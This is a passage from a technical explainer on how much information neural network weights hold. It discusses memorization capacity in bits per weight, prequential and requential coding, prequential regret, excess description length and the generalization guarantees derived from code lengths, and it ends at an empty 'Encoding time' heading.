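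### How many bits fit in a weight

Other measurements of capacity give lower numbers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses the random-data method of Morris and colleagues on small transformers with random labels, and reports 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) uses random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object. It also describes an earlier result by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used invented biographies.

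| | Training data | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures per fact | Invented biographies | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures per fact | Invented biographies | 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger datasets | Random facts | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

These are all lower bounds on what a network could hold, because a better-trained network might store more. The biographies show how much training can matter. Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier studies, including that of Morris and colleagues, trained too briefly and tuned too few hyperparameters. They trained for up to 40,000 passes over the facts and searched over more hyperparameters, yet their figure is lower than 3.5. This is probably partly because they looked for the smallest network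 that recalls every fact, whereas Morris and colleagues also counted partial knowledge of a sequence.

Basareh and colleagues emphasize a different result, that the number of facts a network can memorize grows exponentially with its width. This can be consistent with a roughly fixed number of bits per weight, because each new subject or object also adds a row to the embedding table, which contained 99% of the weights in their largest experiment. In another experiment, they kept the number of facts at 9,216 and reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96. The table shrank, and the width the network needed rose from 6 to 45. Counting all weights, the network stored about 2.2 bits per weight with 9,216 entities and 1.8 with 96, so the total number of weights stayed roughly proportional to the information.

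Basareh and colleagues also tried facts with some structure. If a relation is symmetric, as with siblings, half of the facts follow from the other half. With thorough tuning, networks could memorize these datasets at a smaller width than they needed for random facts, but the difference disappeared when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size. A badly trained network may therefore memorize facts that a better trained one would infer from other facts.

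### A reference model in place of the source

Nobody knows the true source of web text, so any measurement on real text needs a reference model to stand in for it, and the result depends on which model is used. If the reference is too weak, anything more that the trained model has learned about the source counts as memorized. If the reference has itself memorized a phone number, the trained model compresses that number no better than the reference does and appears not to have memorized it. This could have happened in the web-text experiments, where the reference model's training data included the trained model's.

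One remedy is to use a reference model trained on similar data without the passage in question. Morris and colleagues note that an existing measure, counterfactual memorization, does essentially this. It requires additional training runs, which take a lot of compute for a large model. Comparing several trained models against the same reference takes less compute. An error in the reference then affects every comparison, though not necessarily equally.

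A harder problem is deciding what the source of the training data is. Suppose a web page gives the opening hours of a village library. If the source is English prose in general, the hours are an accident of this sample. But they are a fact about the source if it is taken to be the world that people write about, and other pages may repeat them. Both choices are legitimate, so a figure for memorized content means little unless the reader knows which source was chosen.

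### Variation that reveals no example

The memorized content of the exact weights can be large even if nobody can recover a single example from them. In the earlier example of a million coin tosses, the only weight is the fraction of heads. For someone who knows the coin is fair, that weight has an entropy of about 11 bits. All 11 bits are memorized content by definition, even though they reveal almost nothing about any single toss.

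If we train a large network on two samples from the same source, it may do equally well both times but end up with different values for billions of weights. For deterministic training, I(W;D|source) equals H(W|source), so all of this variation counts as memorized. The total could come close to the full storage size of the network, with most of it in digits that don't affect the network's answers.

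Morris and colleagues avoid most of this problem by measuring what the network's predictions reveal about the examples, so differences between weights that don't affect the predictions don't change the result. Achille and Soatto's noise has a similar effect because it destroys digits that the network doesn't need, but their result depends on how much noise we allow.

Measuring memorization one example at a time can also miss information. Suppose a network stores only whether two secret bits are equal. It has memorized one bit about the pair but nothing about either bit alone. Morris and colleagues prove that, for independent examples, the sum of the amounts memorized about each example is a lower bound on the total.

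Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) stress in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that their results about memorized information don't establish whether an attacker can extract it. In experiments on artificial data, however, they reconstructed training examples from simple classifiers by searching for inputs that the classifier rated as very likely to belong to the target class.

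### Rare examples

Memorized content can also be necessary for good predictions. Vitaly Feldman argued this in 2020 for data with a long tail, meaning many small groups that each appear once or twice in a sample. According to *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), he showed that a learner's accuracy on the tail depends on how well it does on groups with a single training example. Brown and colleagues recount that Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that memorized labels also help on standard image datasets.

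Brown and colleagues extend the argument from labels to whole examples. In one of their tasks, each example is a string of d bits that belongs to one of many groups. Strings in the same group have the same bits at certain positions, and the remaining bits are random. The learner has to identify which group a new string belongs to.

Suppose each string has 1,000 bits, a group fixes 100 of them, and the learner has seen only one member. A new member will agree with it in about 550 bits, and a string from another group in about 500, so comparing new strings with the stored one works fairly well. But one member doesn't show which 100 bits are fixed, so the learner has to keep all 1,000, including 900 bits of noise. With eleven members, on average fewer than one of the 900 free bits would agree in all of them by chance, and the learner could discard nearly all the noise.

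Brown and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when many groups appear only once. Any learner whose error is close to the best possible must satisfy

I(W;D|source) ≥ c × n × d

for n examples and some constant c > 0. It makes no difference what kind of model or training method it uses. If the learner knew the source, it could ignore the data and write down the best classifier, and the memorized content would be zero. The learner therefore has to memorize because it doesn't know the source, and not because of some defect in neural networks.

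This result is only suggestive for real data, because the proof assumes that the groups are independent, which isn't true of images or language. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions to hold without that assumption, as long as the data mixes useful and irrelevant details that the learner can't tell apart. If so, methods that limit memorization, by compressing the network or by adding noise to protect privacy, will lose accuracy mainly on rare cases, and a network with less memorized content won't always be better.

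## Prequential coding: estimating the information in the weights from the loss curve

Nobody can compute these entropies for a real network, so an estimate has to use something recorded during training. The loss curve is the obvious candidate because it measures how badly the network predicted each batch before training on it. The prequential code turns this curve into a description length by encoding each example with a model trained on the earlier ones. This approach goes back to A. P. Dawid's work in 1984.

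### Sending labels while training on them

Suppose a sender has a set of labelled images, and a receiver has the same images without the labels. They agree in advance on the seed and the training code, so both start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first label using the network's predicted probabilities, and the receiver decodes it using the same probabilities. Both then train on this labelled image, and because training is deterministic, their networks stay identical. They repeat these steps for each remaining label, using the updated network each time.

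The length of the whole message is

L = Σ log₂ 1/pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the i-th label after training on the labels before it. At the end, the receiver has every label and also the trained weights, although the sender never sent a weight. The receiver can even train for another hundred passes over the data and get the sender's final network, since this requires no further message.

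In terms of the recipe, the network itself has compressed the data. With X for the images, Y for the labels and W for the final weights,

K(Y,W|X) ≤ L + K(s) + K(T) + O(1).

Retraining an image classifier after every label would take far too long, so Blier and Ollivier send the labels in blocks and retrain only between blocks. They encode the first block with a uniform code, which gives every class the same probability. For a language model that makes one pass over its text, prequential coding needs no extra training. Each batch is new when the network first predicts it, so L is the sum of the losses already logged during training.

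Bellard's text compressor NNCP works this way, so its decompressor trains on the text it has recovered so far. If rounding on the receiver's machine changes a probability slightly, the decoder can output a wrong symbol. It then trains on that symbol, so its network no longer matches the sender's and the rest of the text is lost. Prequential coding therefore requires training to be exactly reproducible, as the recipe bound does.

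### How well networks compress labels

Blier and Ollivier compared several ways to send the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2018. These are the lengths in thousands of bits:

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform code, no network | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each, then labels | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Compressed weights, then labels | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
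| Prequential code | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The second and third rows include only the weights, so the full messages would be even longer. The variational code is the method mentioned earlier that penalizes information in the weights during training.

With the prequential code, a convolutional network compresses the MNIST labels to 2.1% of their original size, or 0.07 bits per label. This figure includes everything the receiver needs to rebuild the weights, except the seed and the training code. Blier and Ollivier conclude that a large number of weights is no obstacle to compression, although the second and third rows alone would suggest that deep networks compress labels very poorly.

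With the best network tested, the first 5,000 CIFAR-10 labels, a tenth of the total, took up more than a third of the message. A large network trained on a few hundred images overfits, and its confident mistakes on the next block can take more bits to correct than uniform guesses would. The best network did better than the uniform code on new labels after about 1,000 images, but needed 5,000 to make up for the extra bits it had used earlier. The first 5,000 labels therefore took about 16,600 bits, the same as in the uniform code. Switching between models during the transmission reduces this waste.

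### Subtracting the data from the message

The message describes the labels and the weights together. To estimate the weights alone, we can use the chain rule. If K(D,W) is the complexity of the data and the weights together, then, up to small terms,

K(W) = K(D,W) − K(D|W).

The message length L stands in for the first term. For the second, we can use the number of bits that the final network needs to encode the same data, which is its training loss summed over the dataset. The difference is

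estimated information in W = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − loss on example i under the final network).

For example, suppose transmitting five batches takes 10, 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits, and encoding each batch with the final network would take 3 bits. The message is 26 bits long, and the final network would encode the same data in 15 bits, so the estimate for the weights is 26 − 15 = 11 bits. The batches contribute 7, 3, 1, 0 and 0 bits to this total. On a graph of the loss, the estimate is the area between the curve and its final level.

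At a more realistic scale, suppose a language model makes one pass over a billion tokens. Its loss averages 4.5 bits per token over the run and ends at 4. The message takes 4.5 billion bits, and encoding the same tokens with the final network would take 4 billion, so the estimate of the information in the weights is 500 million bits.

Blier and Ollivier suggested interpreting the difference as information in the weights, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks*, wrote out the argument from the chain rule. Finzi and colleagues point out that the estimate is small both for random data, where the loss never falls, and for very simple data, where it falls almost at once. The estimate is large only if the loss keeps falling substantially for a long time.

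We can check this estimate on a million tosses of a fair coin. Let the single weight be the estimated chance of heads, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which the trainer updates after each toss. If h of the n tosses are heads, the message takes log₂(n + 1) + log₂(n choose h) bits. On average, this is about 9.6 bits more than encoding the same tosses with the final weight. The estimate is therefore slightly below the weight's entropy, which is about 11 bits.

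### Two gaps in the argument

Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why the estimate isn't rigorous. The first is that L and the final code length are both upper bounds on the complexities they estimate, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound on the difference between the true values. In the example of the five batches, suppose the true complexities are 20 bits for the data and weights together and 5 bits for the data given the weights. Both are below the measured 26 and 15 bits, but the complexity of the weights is then 20 − 5 = 15 bits, which is more than the estimate of 26 − 15 = 11 bits.

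The error can be enormous. Suppose the training code copies the whole training text into a block of weights that the network always multiplies by zero. The copy never affects a prediction, so it changes neither the loss curve nor the estimate. Encoding the text with the final network's predictions still takes billions of bits, but a program that reads the weights directly can reproduce the text with only a copy instruction.

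The estimate can also be far too high. Suppose a network has only memorized its 2,554 training pairs in addition modulo 113. If it guesses uniformly on every new pair, encoding each answer takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits when the pair is new and almost none with the final network, so the estimate is about 17,400 bits. But a one-line rule produces all the answers, so given the pairs and the training code, the weights have a description barely longer than that rule and the seed.

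The second gap is that the chain rule shows that a program of about the estimated length exists, but doesn't guarantee that it can output the weights in a reasonable time. The rule can fail when programs have limited time. For example, if the data are two large primes and their product, a short program can quickly compute the product from the primes. An equally short program can find the primes from the product by trying every possible factor, but no known program does this quickly. With unlimited time, the total description length is about the same whichever we describe first, but with limited time it can depend heavily on the order.

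Finzi and colleagues use the prequential estimate to measure epiplexity, the length of the model in the best two-part description of the data by programs with limited running time. They compared the estimate with requential coding, which, unlike prequential coding, gives an explicit code for a network with a known running time. The prequential estimate was typically several times larger, but the two methods usually ranked datasets similarly. Finzi and colleagues recommend the prequential estimate for rough comparisons, particularly when the network has already been trained.

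### A theorem about the average estimate

Yang and colleagues study the same difference, which they call the prequential regret, and prove that under one condition its average can't be lower than the entropy of the weights. For deterministic training, their result is

H(W|X) ≤ average of (L − final code length).

The condition is that the final network must give the actual labels at least as high a probability as they have among all the sets of labels that would have led training to exactly the same weights. For example, if 1,000 equally likely sets of labels lead to the same weights, the network must give the actual labels a probability of at least 1/1,000.

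The proof is short. Fix the images, let P(Y) be the probability of the labels, and let P(W) be the total probability of all the label sets that lead to W. Among those sets, the actual labels have probability P(Y)/P(W). If q is the probability that the final network gives to the labels, the condition is

q ≥ P(Y)/P(W), or log₂ 1/P(W) ≤ log₂ 1/P(Y) − log₂ 1/q.

Averaging both sides gives H(W|X) ≤ H(Y|X) − average final code length. No code can be shorter on average than the entropy, so H(Y|X) is at most the average of L, and the result follows. If training involves real randomness, I(Y;W|X) replaces H(W|X), as before.

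The condition fails for the coin tosses, so the average estimate of 9.6 bits came out below the 11 bits of entropy. When exactly 500,000 tosses are heads, for example, the final weight gives each particular sequence a probability about 1,250 times lower than one divided by the number of sequences with that many heads.

Yang and colleagues say that the condition fails when a network underfits, as here, or memorizes strongly. If the weights identify the labels uniquely, the labels have a probability of 1 given the weights, so the network would have to predict all of them with certainty for the condition to hold. Yang and colleagues think that many sets of labels typically lead to the same weights. That seems unlikely for the exact weights of a large network, since changing a single label would almost certainly change at least one bit of them.

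Memorization can't break the result by much if the training loss is low. Under deterministic training, the labels determine the weights, so H(W|X) ≤ H(Y|X) ≤ average of L without any condition. The regret can therefore fall short of the entropy by no more than the final training loss. With 15,000 images and a loss of 0.01 bits each, the shortfall is at most 150 bits. But this also means that the theorem adds very little to the recipe bound when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly. In Shannon's terms, the recipe bound is that weights computed from a message can't have more entropy than the message has bits.

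They also derive a guarantee about test errors from the regret, but it is empty. A pool of m + n examples is split at random into m for training and n for testing, and the description of the network has to include the split. If there are C possible splits, this takes log₂ C bits, and the guarantee can then exclude only outcomes with a probability below some threshold smaller than 1/C. Suppose a network gets all m training examples right and all n test examples wrong. The probability that a random split puts every error in the test set is exactly 1/C, so the guarantee doesn't exclude this network, however small the regret is. Allowing some training errors doesn't help. The lookup table for modular addition had no guarantee for the same reason.

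### Regret and the generalization gap in experiments

The evidence that regret is related to generalization is therefore experimental. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, each on 15,000 images, using three depths, three weight decay settings, three batch sizes, four seeds and five subsets of the data. They sent the labels in up to 40 blocks, each somewhat larger than the last, and continued training the same network from block to block. They compared the regret per image with the generalization gap, measured as test loss minus training loss or as the same difference in error rates.

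The correlation was 0.92 for both versions of the gap. Rank correlations were lower, at 0.88 by Spearman's measure and 0.68 or 0.69 by Kendall's. A Kendall value of 0.68 means that in about 84% of pairs of networks, the one with more regret has the larger gap. An older estimate of the information the weights hold about the training set, made by fitting a bell curve to the weights, had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. In a second experiment with 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlations were again around 0.9 or higher. Three of these networks had negative regret, which can't bound any description length. All three fitted less than a quarter of their training labels.

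Part of this correlation is built in, because the same quantity appears in both measures. Per image,

regret = average loss on new images during training − final training loss

generalization gap = final loss on new images − final training loss.

If the three losses were unrelated but varied equally from network to network, subtracting the training loss from the other two would give a correlation of 0.5. If the training loss varied more than the other two, the correlation would be even higher. Yang and colleagues calculated the CIFAR-10 correlations only for networks with a training accuracy above 85%, so the training loss probably didn't vary much. But if we ignore the training loss, both measures become losses on new images. Every image in the second half of the CIFAR-10 message is coded by a network trained on at least 6,600 others. A design that predicts new images well after 6,600 examples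 will probably also do so after 15,000.

A fairer test would correlate the message length with the final test loss, without subtracting anything, and compare the result with a simple baseline such as the loss on the last block. The regret has the practical advantage of needing no separate test set, because each block acts as one before the network trains on it. But when training makes many passes over the data, an ordinary training log isn't enough to calculate the regret, because the network has to finish training on each block before the next one arrives.

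### Subtracting the test loss instead

Zhang and colleagues object that subtracting the training loss mixes knowledge that helps on new examples with noise that the network has merely remembered. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid this by subtracting the test loss. For n training examples, their measure is

excess description length = L − n × test loss.

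They developed it to distinguish whether fine-tuning a language model brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. Bringing out an existing ability may take very few examples. They point out that a single label can decide between many possible rules. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes" for some input, the label "yes" has a probability of 1/1,024 and takes ten bits to encode, even though there are only two possible answers.

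The message is the same in both measures, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

regret − excess description length = n × (test loss − training loss).

For example, suppose both sides continue training on the same five batches after the last one has arrived. Encoding a training batch with the final network now takes only 1 bit, but encoding a new batch still takes 3. The message remains 26 bits long. The regret is 26 − 5 = 21 bits, and the excess description length is 26 − 15 = 11 bits. They differ by 10 bits, which is the 2-bit gap between new and training batches summed over five batches.

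One possible reading is that the 11 bits are learned structure and the 10 bits are memorized content, and random labels seem to support it. Encoding 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels with uniform guesses takes about 166,000 bits. If the final network fits all the labels but guesses uniformly on new images, the regret is 166,000 bits and the excess description length is zero. The gap then accounts for all 166,000 bits, as it should for labels that can only be memorized.

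However, real networks that have memorized random labels don't guess uniformly. Suppose the final network gives one class a probability of 99% on every new image and divides the rest equally among the other nine. Since the new labels are random too, encoding each one takes an average of 8.8 bits instead of 3.3. The summed gap is then about 442,000 bits, while the labels contain only 166,000 bits to memorize. If the networks used to send the message guessed uniformly and only the final one is overconfident, the excess description length is about −276,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that the measure is non-negative on average if training never worsens the expected loss on new data, but they acknowledge that it can be negative when a network trains long past overfitting.

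Achille and Soatto's breakdown of the training loss shows exactly what the gap contains. On average, the test loss is the unpredictability of the labels to someone who knows the data source, plus whatever the network loses by predicting new examples imperfectly. Subtracting the training loss gives

summed gap = memorized label information + excess loss on new examples − excess loss on training examples.

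The last term is the part of the training loss due to information about the source that the weights lack or the network doesn't use. The gap equals the memorized label information only if the two excess losses cancel. If the network predicts new examples perfectly, the gap is a lower bound on that information, but if the network is overconfident, the gap can be far too high. Information in unused weights doesn't widen the gap.

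Excess description length can't be equated with learned structure either. Take the two checkpoints of the network that learns addition modulo 113, and suppose that the sender codes every answer with a network that has only memorized the earlier pairs. Both checkpoints fit the training pairs perfectly:

| | Message (bits) | Regret (bits) | Excess description length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 500, guesses uniformly on new pairs | 17,400 | 17,400 | 0 |
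| Step 40,000, correct on all pairs | 17,400 | 17,400 | 17,400 |

Only the measure based on test loss separates the network that can add from the one that can't, which none of the bounds based on the recipe could do. But 17,400 bits is far more than it takes to state the rule. The number measures how many bits it took to encode the labels before the network found the rule, so a training method that found it sooner would give a lower value for the same final ability. Donoway and colleagues accept that the result depends on the training method, so comparisons between datasets need to keep the method fixed.

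Zhang and colleagues proposed another measure, which doesn't use the training examples. They send the labels of a set of new examples twice with the prequential code, once starting from the untrained network and once from the trained one. The number of bits saved by starting from the trained network is their estimate of how much information it has about the task. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, this estimate stays near zero no matter how many examples the network was trained on.

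Their measure is also roughly additive, as information should be. Learning the full CIFAR-10 task from scratch came to about 5,100 bits. Learning first to tell the vehicles apart and then the full task came to 4,800 bits in total, and so did starting with the animals. These values depend on the number of new examples in the message, which was 5,000 here, so they can be used to compare networks but not as absolute amounts of information.

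### Predicting which features a network learns

The estimate can be useful for predictions even when its absolute value is doubtful. To explain simplicity bias, Marty and colleagues use the area under the loss curve and above the final loss as the model's description length, L(p). In their digit task, a network can rely on the digit's shape, its colour or a watermark. To estimate L(p) for a network that relies on shape, they shuffle the colours and watermarks so that only shape predicts the label, train networks on increasing amounts of this data, and measure the area. They do the same for colour and for the watermark.

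Adding N times the loss per example on the original data gives a predicted total code length for each clue at each training set size N. The predicted switch from one clue to another is where their totals cross. To find the actual switch, Marty and colleagues trained networks on the original data, then shuffled one clue at a time in the test set and measured how far the accuracy fell. They varied the reliability of the clues and the number of watermark patterns to memorize. Across all these settings, the predicted and actual training set sizes at the switch had a correlation of 0.976.

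This result is stronger than a correlation between two losses with a shared term, because the code lengths come from networks that had only one useful clue, while the switches occur in networks that had more than one. But it isn't fully independent evidence that training favours short descriptions. The area under the loss curve is small when a network learns a clue from few examples, so "simple" here means easy for this kind of network to learn. The prediction could succeed because networks use whatever they can learn from the data they have, even if nothing in training favours compression itself.

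The theory also assumes that each candidate model uses a single clue. In the experiments, networks near a predicted switch used both clues at once and shifted gradually from one to the other. Marty and colleagues expect this blending to be more common in real tasks, where many features each predict part of the answer.

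## Requential coding: replacing the dataset with selected samples of the model's own

A prequential code rebuilds the weights without listing them, but it has to contain the exact training data. Suppose the data come from a source P*, and Pₜ is the network's prediction for batch Xₜ before training on it. The average length of the message is then

Σ H(Xₜ) + Σ KL(P*‖Pₜ).

The first sum is the entropy of the data, which takes up space even if the network predicts perfectly. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

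KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ Q(x)/P(x),

which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from Q with a code designed for P. It is zero if the two agree.

Qiu and colleagues argue that a description of the network needn't include either sum in full. Another batch from the same source would have trained an equally good network, so the description doesn't have to specify this particular one. A network also learns only a little from each batch, so the description doesn't have to encode the network's whole distance from the source at every step. Their method, requential coding (July 2026), keeps the seed and the training code, but the network trains on samples it generates itself, and the description records only which samples to use.

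### Training on numbered samples

The method needs two networks. The student is the network that the code describes. The teacher usually has the same design and trains on the real data. The sender has both networks, while the receiver has only the untrained student, the training code and the seed. Each step goes like this:

1. The seed and the student's current probabilities define a numbered list of candidate batches, which is the same for both sides.
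2. The sender picks one candidate, using a rule that makes the result a random sample from the teacher.
3. The sender transmits the candidate's number.
4. The receiver regenerates that batch, and both sides train the student on it.
5. The sender trains the teacher on more real data.

The receiver ends up with the student's exact weights without ever having the teacher or any of the real data. The random number generator can compute any entry in the list directly, so the receiver doesn't have to generate the candidates the sender rejected. As with prequential coding, both sides need exactly reproducible arithmetic, because a rounding difference could make the same number refer to a different batch.

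This is still a training recipe, with the list of numbers in place of the dataset. If W_S stands for the student's weights,

K(W_S) ≤ length of the messages + K(s) + K(T) + O(1),

where T now includes the code for generating samples and decoding messages.

### How many bits a selection takes

The selection step is an example of relative entropy coding, a way to transmit a random sample from one distribution by choosing among samples from another. Suppose the student gives a sentence a probability of 1/8 and the teacher gives it a probability of 1. On average, the sentence first appears as the student's eighth sample, and identifying it ideally takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the student and the teacher have the same distribution, the student's first sample is already a random sample from the teacher, so the sender can always choose number 1. This takes almost no space, however unpredictable the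 text is.

In an intermediate case, the student might give heads a probability of 50% and the teacher 75%. The sender can go through the student's tosses in order, accepting every head and one in three tails at random. Heads then make up three quarters of the accepted tosses, matching the teacher's probability. The divergence is 0.19 bits per toss, while the teacher's tosses have an entropy of 0.81 bits each.

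The messages are somewhat longer than the divergence, because each number has to mark its own end and the receiver doesn't know how large to expect it to be. In the code that Qiu and colleagues use, the number 8 takes 8 bits instead of 3. With a more efficient selection rule than the one for the coin, they prove that the average length of the message at step t is at most

KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)) + 5.21 bits,

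where Qₜ is the teacher and Pₜ the student. For a single toss, the last two terms far outweigh the first. For a batch of a million tosses, the divergence is about 189,000 bits and the other terms add only about 40. The batches in their experiments contain more than 100,000 tokens, so the code length is practically the sum of the divergences over all steps.

We can measure this sum without sending anything. The selected batch is a random sample from the teacher, so Qiu and colleagues sample from the teacher directly, train the student on the result, and add up log₂ Qₜ(X)/Pₜ(X). This takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. Finzi and colleagues, who used the same method to estimate epiplexity, found it 2 to 10 times slower in practice because the teacher has to keep generating text. For a run with 100 million weights, Qiu and colleagues estimate a 99% probability that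 the length of the actual messages differs from the average by less than 1%.

### Choosing a teacher

Any series of teachers gives a valid code for the student it produces. A good teacher is far enough ahead of the student to be useful, but close enough that the student's samples need little correction. Qiu and colleagues start the teacher and the student from the same weights, so the divergence between them is zero at first. They then shorten the code in two ways.

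One way to shorten the code is to generate the student's training samples from a running average of the teacher's recent weights. Averaging smooths out random fluctuations in the teacher, which would otherwise take bits to transmit.

The other is to reset the teacher at certain steps to an exact copy of the student, then train it on real data until it predicts as well as it did before the reset. The student isn't trained during this time, so the sender transmits nothing. The new teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was. The teacher may train on many more tokens than the student. For one dataset, it could use up to 20 billion real tokens while the student trained on 2 billion generated ones. Models compared at equal numbers of student tokens may therefore have used different amounts of real data.

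### Code lengths for text and image models

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on transformers with 100 million weights, each trained on 2 billion tokens. The datasets were OpenWebText (web text split into characters), FineWeb (web text split into GPT-2's tokens) and CIFAR-5M (small grey images with one token per pixel). The prequential code was longer than the 3.2 billion bits needed to store the weights at 32 bits each. The requential code was shorter than 400 million bits, or 4 bits per weight, on all three datasets, and far shorter on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M. It was also well below the estimate from the loss curve.

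Qiu and colleagues report a rate near 1 bit per weight for language models trained on 20 tokens per weight. At 4 bits per token, the training text for such a model takes 80 bits per weight, so replacing it with selected samples makes the recipe about 80 times shorter. The recipe is then well below the break-even point for 16-bit weights, but it describes a different network.

A short code also limits memorization in the student. Its weights can't hold more information about the real data than their own complexity, which at this rate is at most about 1 bit per weight. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of about 3.5 bits per weight, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also describes capacity as a few bits per weight. The student therefore uses less than a third of its capacity for memorizing training data.

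### Larger networks with shorter codes

Larger networks need fewer bits to reach a given loss. Qiu and colleagues trained networks from 1.7 million to 247 million weights on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M, and up to a billion weights on FineWeb. For each dataset, they measured the length of each network's code when it reached the final loss of the smallest network they plotted. The code became shorter as the number of weights increased by up to about a hundredfold. For the largest networks, it was well below 1 bit per weight, which no method that stores every weight separately can achieve.

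Ensembles show the same pattern. Qiu and colleagues trained groups of one, two, four and eight networks, each with 77 million weights, and averaged the predictions within each group. The members started from different seeds but trained on the same selected samples, so one series of messages was enough to rebuild the group. The group of eight had over 600 million weights, yet its code was shorter than that of a single network with the same loss.

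Qiu and colleagues attribute the advantage of larger networks to their learning more from each sample. They add that part of the advantage comes from the extra computation a larger network uses during decoding, and that smaller networks could probably be compressed further with a larger network's help.

This qualification is important for K, which ignores running time. A program could decode the large network, generate text with it, and train a small network on that text. If the small network reached the same loss, its description would be only slightly longer than the large network's. The results show that large networks can be simple, but not that small networks with the same loss have to be more complex.

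### Guarantees about loss on new data

The conditional recipe bound can't guarantee anything about new examples, because the description has the training data as an input. The receiver of a requential code doesn't have the data, so the code length can go into such a guarantee. Qiu and colleagues use a theorem by Marc Finzi and others for language models. With high probability,

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C,

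where V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ depends on how much the loss varies between tokens. C is the length of the code in bits, multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the number of real training tokens, plus a very small term for the chance of failure. The losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). The theorem applies to a slightly smoothed version of the network's predictions.

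Take a network with 20 training tokens per weight and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Ignoring the Σ term, the guaranteed gap between training loss and expected loss depends on the code as follows:

| Code length per weight | C | C ln V (nats) | √(2C) (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 4 bits | 0.139 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 2.03 |

The second row corresponds to 4-bit quantization, which rounds every weight to one of 16 values and gave the best earlier guarantees for language models trained at this ratio. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with an ideal version of quantization, in which rounding doesn't make the predictions worse. Their guarantee was still better at 20 tokens per weight, and it improved as the networks grew. On OpenWebText, the guaranteed gap fell to 0.26 nats per character at 247 million weights. With the data fixed at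 2 billion tokens, the guaranteed loss there fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the networks grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters would give a loss of 4.56.

The number of bits per weight also fell as networks grew, roughly as a power law. If this continued indefinitely, the guaranteed gap would shrink to zero, but that extrapolates far beyond the networks tested, which had at most a billion weights.

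Requential coding's advantage over quantization also depends on the amount of training data per weight. Qwen3 8B was trained on about 4,400 tokens per weight. If these tokens were all distinct and rounding the weights to 4 bits did no harm, the same calculation would give a gap of only about 0.04 nats. With this much data, a crude code is already short enough, so requential coding matters less.

The theorem's guarantee covers only the loss we would expect if the source drew each token again after the same preceding text as in the training data. It doesn't cover new documents, which contain preceding text that the network has never seen. Qiu and colleagues find that the guarantee follows the measured test loss as networks grow, which is evidence that it is informative, but the theorem alone doesn't establish this.

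### Repeated passes over the same text

Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several passes over 100 million tokens to see how memorization affects the code. The training loss kept falling, but the code grew fast enough to cancel the benefit, and the guarantee was best after about one pass. They interpret this as predicting that the network gradually overfits as it memorizes the data. A method such as quantization, which looks only at the final weights, would miss this memorization because it uses the same number of bits per weight after every pass.

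Part of this result is built into the method. Every message lengthens the code, while the number of distinct tokens stays at 100 million, so the penalty would rise even if the network memorized nothing after the first pass, as long as the student and the teacher still disagreed slightly. To isolate memorization, we would need a second run with new text in every pass. How much more the code grows with repeated text than with new text would be a better measure of what repetition adds. The guarantee is only an upper limit, so the best guarantee need not coincide with the best test loss.

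Training for a single pass doesn't rule out memorization either. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* reports that larger networks need fewer presentations to memorize a sequence, and that large ones can memorize it after one. Its experiments used random sequences, and the networks memorized new sequences faster with practice. It is harder to measure how often this happens with ordinary text, because a network that gets better at language in general also needs to memorize less of each sentence.

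### Ranking datasets by learnable structure

The code length can also measure how much there is to learn from a dataset. Qiu and colleagues trained networks for one pass on 5 billion tokens each of random strings, repetitive strings, images and text. The codes for random and repetitive strings were short, the code for images was much longer, and the code for text was longest.

The two simplest datasets, random strings and repetitive strings, have short requential codes. On random strings, the teacher has nothing to learn and keeps predicting uniformly, so the student's own samples are already as good as the teacher's. On repetitive strings, the teacher learns the pattern almost at once and the student soon catches up. By contrast, the recipe with the original dataset is extremely long for random strings. The prequential code is also extremely long for random strings, and its lengths for images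 and text were similar. Quantization gives the same length for any dataset, because the length depends only on the number of weights.

The ranking depends on how the data are split into tokens, because a pixel and a piece of a word each count as one token but can contain very different amounts of information. A different kind of network might also find more structure in images. The comparison therefore shows only that these transformers learned more from this amount of text than from the same number of pixels.

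The method is also too slow for some uses. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), which builds on epiplexity, aims to train networks directly to find structure. This requires a signal for each batch that shows how to adjust the weights and takes little compute to produce. According to the paper, neither prequential nor requential coding naturally provides one.

### Encoding time

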